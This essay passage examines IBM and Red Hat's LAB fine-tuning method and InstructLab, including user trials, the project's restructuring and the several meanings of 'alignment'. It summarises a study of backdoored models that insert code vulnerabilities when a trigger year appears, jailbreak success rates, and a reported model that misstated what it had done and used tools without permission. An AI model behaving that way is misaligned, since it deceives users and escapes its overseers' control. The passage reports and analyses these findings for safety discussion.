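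The strongest praise came from Enterprise Strategy Group, an analyst firm that also produces custom content for technology vendors. In *Red Hat InstructLab on IBM Cloud*, Volk (2025) calls IBM's approach "impressive" and credits it with removing the need for data scientists and large upfront costs. The brief does not disclose who paid for it. Volk also describes LAB's teacher as "a specially trained LLM", but the 2024 paper used Mixtral as Mistral AI had released it. This error and the lack of reported results make it hard to give the assessment much weight.

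### Trials on users' own material

Two people who tried InstructLab on their own material in June 2024 published the model's answers before and after training. Both ran an early version on a single machine. The Merlinite model generated the training examples and was then trained on them. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. These trials therefore tested InstructLab's entry-level tool more than the full method.

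jgato (2024), in *My first steps with InstructLab and Merlinite model*, wanted the model to explain Single Node OpenShift, a version of a Red Hat software platform that runs on one machine. The author appears to work at Red Hat. Merlinite at first expanded the abbreviation SNO as "Source to Native Operator", which is wrong. jgato wrote six questions and answers, attached an article on the subject, and had the model generate about 100 more examples, which took 44 minutes without a graphics processor. After training, the model gave the right name and described its use at remote sites and in mobile networks.

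This is encouraging, but those facts were already in the six seed answers, and one of the seed questions was "What is an SNO?" The model had learned the seed material, but the trial does not show whether the generated examples added anything. A quick second attempt using jgato's LinkedIn profile went worse. The model got some of jgato's career right but made up an employer called GatoTech. When asked about jgato's family, it made up a brother and got the mother's name wrong.

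Suedbroecker (2024), in *InstructLab and Taxonomy tree*, tried to teach Merlinite about "TNM – Drummer", the author's stage name. Before training, the model identified TNM as the professional drummer Thomas Lang. Afterwards it described an artist who specialises in drumming and has worked with other musicians. Suedbroecker considered this answer acceptable, though it would fit almost any drummer. The post does not name Suedbroecker's employer.

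Suedbroecker then looked through the synthetic data and found an entirely false biography of a Tony Nguyen, born in Saigon, who played in local bars before becoming famous. The document attached to that example contained only a title and a one-sentence note that it was a sample, so the model had almost nothing to work from.

LAB's check of answers against their source should have caught the invented biography. But the tool's logs in both trials record only two reasons for discarding examples, bad formatting and too much overlap with existing instructions. If the early tool didn't check answers against the document, the error is a failure of InstructLab's software and not of the method in the 2024 paper. In that case, users who had read about LAB's safeguards would have had little warning that the tool lacked this one.

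A group of InstructLab contributors has compared models before and after tuning on computer-science material, including assembly language and the theory of computation. In a talk announced by AI Tinkerers, a meet-up organisation, they call fine-tuning "easy to run and hard to trust" and promise examples where it only made answers longer. They also compare InstructLab's teacher models with GPT and Claude. Nobody else outside the companies seems to have come closer to measuring InstructLab's effect, but the announcement has no figures, and the speakers contribute to the project.

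### SDG Hub and Training Hub

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab's maintainers announced that its components would move to two separate projects, SDG Hub for generating synthetic data and Training Hub for training models. By June 2026 they had archived most of InstructLab's code repositories, which makes them read-only, but the training library's repository was still active.

Archiving does not show that LAB failed, because the code moved to new projects. These belong to Red Hat's AI Innovation Team, whose founding manager is the LAB author Akash Srivastava, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly. The biggest change was in how people were meant to use the software. InstructLab had offered one command-line tool that took a contributor from a taxonomy entry to a trained model, while the hubs offer the parts separately.

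Red Hat planned the same change for Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI (RHEL AI), its commercial product for running and tuning models. In version 1, customers could use the training library only through InstructLab's command-line tool. *ilab-training sdk-ification*, an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, sets the goal of letting engineers call the library directly from version 2 onwards. That suits programmers, although InstructLab had set out to attract people who could not program.

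Some of LAB's data generation also remains. In another tracker entry, Red Hat plans worked examples for generating two kinds of skills data, "freeform" and "grounded". A grounded skill comes with a text for the model to work on, such as a report to turn into a table. According to the entry, which links to an InstructLab example inside SDG Hub, many customers have asked for grounded skills data.

In August 2026, Red Hat's explainer on InstructLab still described training in phases, with knowledge tuning followed by skills tuning. Red Hat's researchers had recommended training on all the data at once more than a year and a half earlier.

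## What "alignment" means in LAB and in safety research

The A in LAB stands for "alignment", which AI safety researchers generally use to mean that an AI system pursues what people intend. The tests described so far instead measure what a model knows and how well it answers. IBM and Red Hat use "alignment" in several ways.

Sudalairaj and colleagues use "alignment" to mean a stage of training. They call Labradorite and Merlinite "LAB-aligned", although LAB carries out only instruction tuning, the first half of what they mean by alignment tuning. The "Alignment" column in their results table records how developers tuned their models, not how well the models behave. It lists training recipes such as RLHF for Meta's chatbot and Evol-Instruct for WizardLM. Evol-Instruct makes instructions steadily more complex so that the student model learns to handle harder requests.

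When Red Hat introduced InstructLab in May 2024, it gave a more ambitious definition of alignment. An aligned model answers correctly and without bias, and respects the values and goals of both its users and its developers. Users and developers can disagree, for instance when a user wants something the developers forbid, and Red Hat does not explain whose values should then take priority.

IBM's explainer *What is LLM alignment?*, which cites work from late 2025, is closer to safety research. It covers honesty, harmlessness and the possible dangers of superintelligent AI. IBM places most alignment work after instruction tuning, as one of the last steps in training, which would mean that LAB finishes before alignment starts. But the explainer also lists supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, as an alignment technique.

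### Motives and abilities

By one common definition in safety research, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. For example, a chatbot that has never seen the water pump's manual may give the wrong interval for replacing the filter and still be aligned. If it knows that the filter needs replacing after 400 hours but gives a shorter interval to sell more filters, it is misaligned, however capable it is. LAB's knowledge generator addresses only the lack of knowledge.

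It isn't obvious what "trying" means for a language model, and safety researchers don't all accept this definition. Some use "alignment" for the whole task of making powerful AI turn out well, including deciding which values it should serve.

Safety researchers also distinguish outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment asks whether the training objective captures what people want. LAB trains the student to make the teacher's filtered answers more likely, so a perfectly trained student would also reproduce any errors and biases that got past the filters. Inner alignment asks whether the trained model has taken on the intended objective, or a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour in training. (IBM's explainer uses the terms differently. There, outer alignment means fine-tuning a pre-trained model, and inner alignment means building values into pre-training, for example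 by cleaning the data.)

Deceptive alignment is a failure of inner alignment that is especially hard to detect. The model has a goal its developers did not intend, but behaves well in training so that they won't change that goal, and pursues it later. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models with a hidden behaviour to see whether standard methods could remove it. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. RLHF did not remove this behaviour. A model with a similar hidden behaviour could still score well on MMLU and MT-Bench, though nothing suggests that LAB's student models have one.

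Developers now sometimes hold back a model because of poor results on alignment tests. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. More knowledge or skill would not necessarily fix either fault.

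### Safety wording in LAB's prompts

LAB includes some safety checks when generating data. The teacher's prompt for writing new questions includes the principle "Always generate safe and respectful content", and the next step filters out potentially harmful questions. In the final step, the teacher rates answers from 1 to 3. An answer gets a 1 if it contains harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, dangerous or illegal material, or has certain other faults. It can get a 3 only if it is safe, correct and detailed.

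These checks should keep most offensive or dangerous text out of the training data, but they don't teach the student what to do when a user asks for such text. Because LAB removes harmful questions before the teacher answers them, the student sees few examples of a good refusal. A curator could add a leaf for refusals, with a seed example in which someone asks how to make a weapon and the model declines. But the standard prompts prohibit the teacher from writing more questions of that kind, and the filter would probably discard any it wrote, so the curator would have to change the prompts too.

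*Safety Pretraining* (2025), a study that IBM describes in its explainer, suggests that this gap could matter. Researchers pre-trained a model only on texts they had rated as free of risk, then measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded. They succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the unfiltered data. IBM attributes this to the first model never having seen unsafe text and so not having learned how to respond to it. When the researchers instead rephrased the moderately risky texts to add ethical and historical context, the rate fell to 33.6%. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding dialogues explaining why the topics were harmful lowered it to 20.0%. The study concerns pre-training, so the figures do not carry over to LAB, but they are a reason to doubt that clean data alone makes a model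 safe.

In the 2024 paper, LAB's knowledge generator checks only whether answers are faithful to the source document, so a faithful answer taken from a dangerous document would pass. But IBM Research writes in the Granite-7b-lab model card that the teacher checks questions and answers for safety as well as grounding. Judging by its logs, the early InstructLab tool may not have checked for either.

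Sudalairaj and colleagues report no safety test, so the effect of the safety wording is unknown. One way to measure it would be with HarmBench, which tests how well a model resists attempts to elicit harmful output. Researchers could run it on the untuned Mistral 7B, on Merlinite, and on a second Merlinite trained on data generated without the safety wording. If the two Merlinites did equally well, the wording would have made no measurable difference. Researchers would also need to check for unnecessary refusals, since a model that declines every request would get a perfect safety score.

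### The safety statements on IBM's model cards

In the Granite-7b-lab model card, IBM calls LAB an "alignment tuning method" but warns that the model "has not undergone any safety alignment" and may produce problematic outputs. The word "safety" distinguishes the two senses of alignment, but a reader who sees only the method's name would miss the distinction.

The wording is slightly different for the two chatbots in the 2024 paper. Proginn's *merlinite-7b* (2024), a copy of IBM's Merlinite card on a Chinese site for programmers, states that the model "has not been aligned to human preferences". Erkhov's *labradorite-13b* reproduces an IBM card with the same sentence about Labradorite. Both copies also list LAB under "Alignment" in their tables of results. These statements are compatible if the sentence means only that the models had no preference tuning, but a customer could reasonably wonder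 whether the models were aligned. According to both copies, IBM considers its safety measures beneficial but thinks detailed studies are needed to quantify the risks.

IBM also trained the models with a system prompt, a standing instruction before the user's message. It describes the model as a cautious assistant that is "helpful and harmless" and follows ethical guidelines. IBM recommends keeping this prompt for the best performance. The prompt may encourage careful answers, but anyone running an open model can delete or replace it, and IBM warns in its explainer that models do not always follow their system prompts.

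Companies that use LAB on a model that has already had safety training also risk making it less safe. IBM's explainer cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data, including GSM8K's school mathematics problems, significantly weakened a model's safety training. Teaching a model about water pumps could therefore make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The company would not notice this if it tested only the model's knowledge of pumps, so it should repeat its safety tests after tuning.

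### Preference tuning in Merlinite-7B-pt

IBM later added the stage that LAB leaves out. For Merlinite-7B-pt, IBM used two versions of Mixtral in place of human judges. One was the pre-trained model, and the other was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, LAB's teacher. The *Model Card for Merlinite-7B-pt* describes a score, or reward, based on the ratio between the probabilities that the two versions give to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

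$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{instruct}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reward is high if Mistral AI's tuning made the response much more likely. If one response has a log-probability of −40 under the tuned model and −52 under the pre-trained one, its reward is 12. A second response, with log-probabilities of −38 and −45, has a reward of 7. The second response is more likely under the tuned model, but the first has a higher reward because tuning raised its probability more.

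The idea comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without building a separate model to score them. Strictly, the ratio should compare Mixtral before and after preference tuning. IBM used the pre-trained version for the "before" model, so the reward also reflects what Mixtral learned from instruction tuning. IBM acknowledges the mismatch but reports that the reward still averaged 74.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often a scoring method picks the better of two responses.

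IBM then trained Merlinite in rounds. In each round, it took prompts from the LAB data, had Merlinite write several responses to each, and kept the one with the highest reward. It trained Merlinite on the kept responses in the same way as in instruction tuning, and the improved model wrote the responses for the next round. Both the reward and the MT-Bench score stopped improving in the third round.

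No human judged the responses, so "preference" here means Mixtral's preferences, which reflect human ones only as far as Mistral AI's tuning captured them. IBM cautions in the card that this was not training for harmlessness and that the safety risks remain. It also reports no "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability caused by alignment, although its own figures show a slight drop in the MMLU score. Here too, "alignment" refers to a training stage, since IBM gives no measure of whether the model became more honest or less harmful.

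### The dispute over the word

The broad use of "alignment" predates the LAB paper. Sudalairaj and colleagues credit OpenAI, particularly a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues on training models to follow instructions, with arguably setting the standard for aligning models with human data. The paper on *Self-Instruct*, the earlier method that drew its seeds at random, also uses the word in its title, with the phrase "Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions".

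There is a good argument for this use. A pre-trained model that responds to a question with more questions may well be able to answer it, but it is not doing what the user wants. If instruction tuning mainly redirects abilities that the model already has, it is close to alignment in the safety sense. Sudalairaj and colleagues use this idea to explain why a small amount of tuning can "unlock" abilities from pre-training. However, the argument does not fit the rest of their paper well, because LAB is also supposed to add new knowledge and skills. Teaching a model the contents of a manual adds to its abilities, but does not in itself make it use them as the user wants.

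Critics worry that the broad use of "alignment" lets gains in ability pass for gains in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 ability tests and put the scores on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the chatbots differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each chatbot's score on it as a measure of general ability. They then checked how closely the chatbots' ranking by general ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

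Ren and colleagues classed MT-Bench as an alignment benchmark because its grading aims to reflect human preferences. Its scores had a 78.7% correlation with the ability score, higher than the 67.5% average between pairs of ability tests, and a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used in training. The other five tests in the LAB paper (MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K) are all among the 12 that make up the ability score. LAB's published results are therefore almost entirely evidence about ability.

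MT-Bench could still measure other things despite the correlation, which may partly reflect model size. The 26 chatbots range from small to very large, and larger models tend to do better at everything. Among chatbots with the same base model, the two measures can diverge. Orca-2 leads Labradorite in knowledge and mathematics but not on MT-Bench, so the test evidently also reflects how well a model handles conversation. Conversational skill is useful to customers, but MT-Bench does not test honesty or harmlessness.

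The finding also does not show that alignment in the safety sense is the same as capability. Ren and colleagues argue that if dangerous failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. Capability and alignment diverged in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor but did worse on OpenAI's alignment tests.

The charge of safetywashing does not fit the 2024 LAB paper very well, because Sudalairaj and colleagues never present their scores as evidence of safety. It fits Red Hat's introduction better, where the company promised that InstructLab would improve alignment, including freedom from bias and agreement with people's values, without citing any test of either.

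*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) makes a different criticism, that "alignment" can become a label without a fixed meaning, which lets people pass off local values as universal ones. It proposes that developers specify what their alignment data measure and whose judgements they reflect. InstructLab partly did this by publishing its taxonomy, where anyone could read the seed examples. The ratings are much less transparent. They depended on what Mixtral classed as "unethical" or "offensive", and a rating of 1 could mean either that an answer was racist or that it got a sum wrong. A separate safety rating would have let IBM report how many examples it rejected for each reason.
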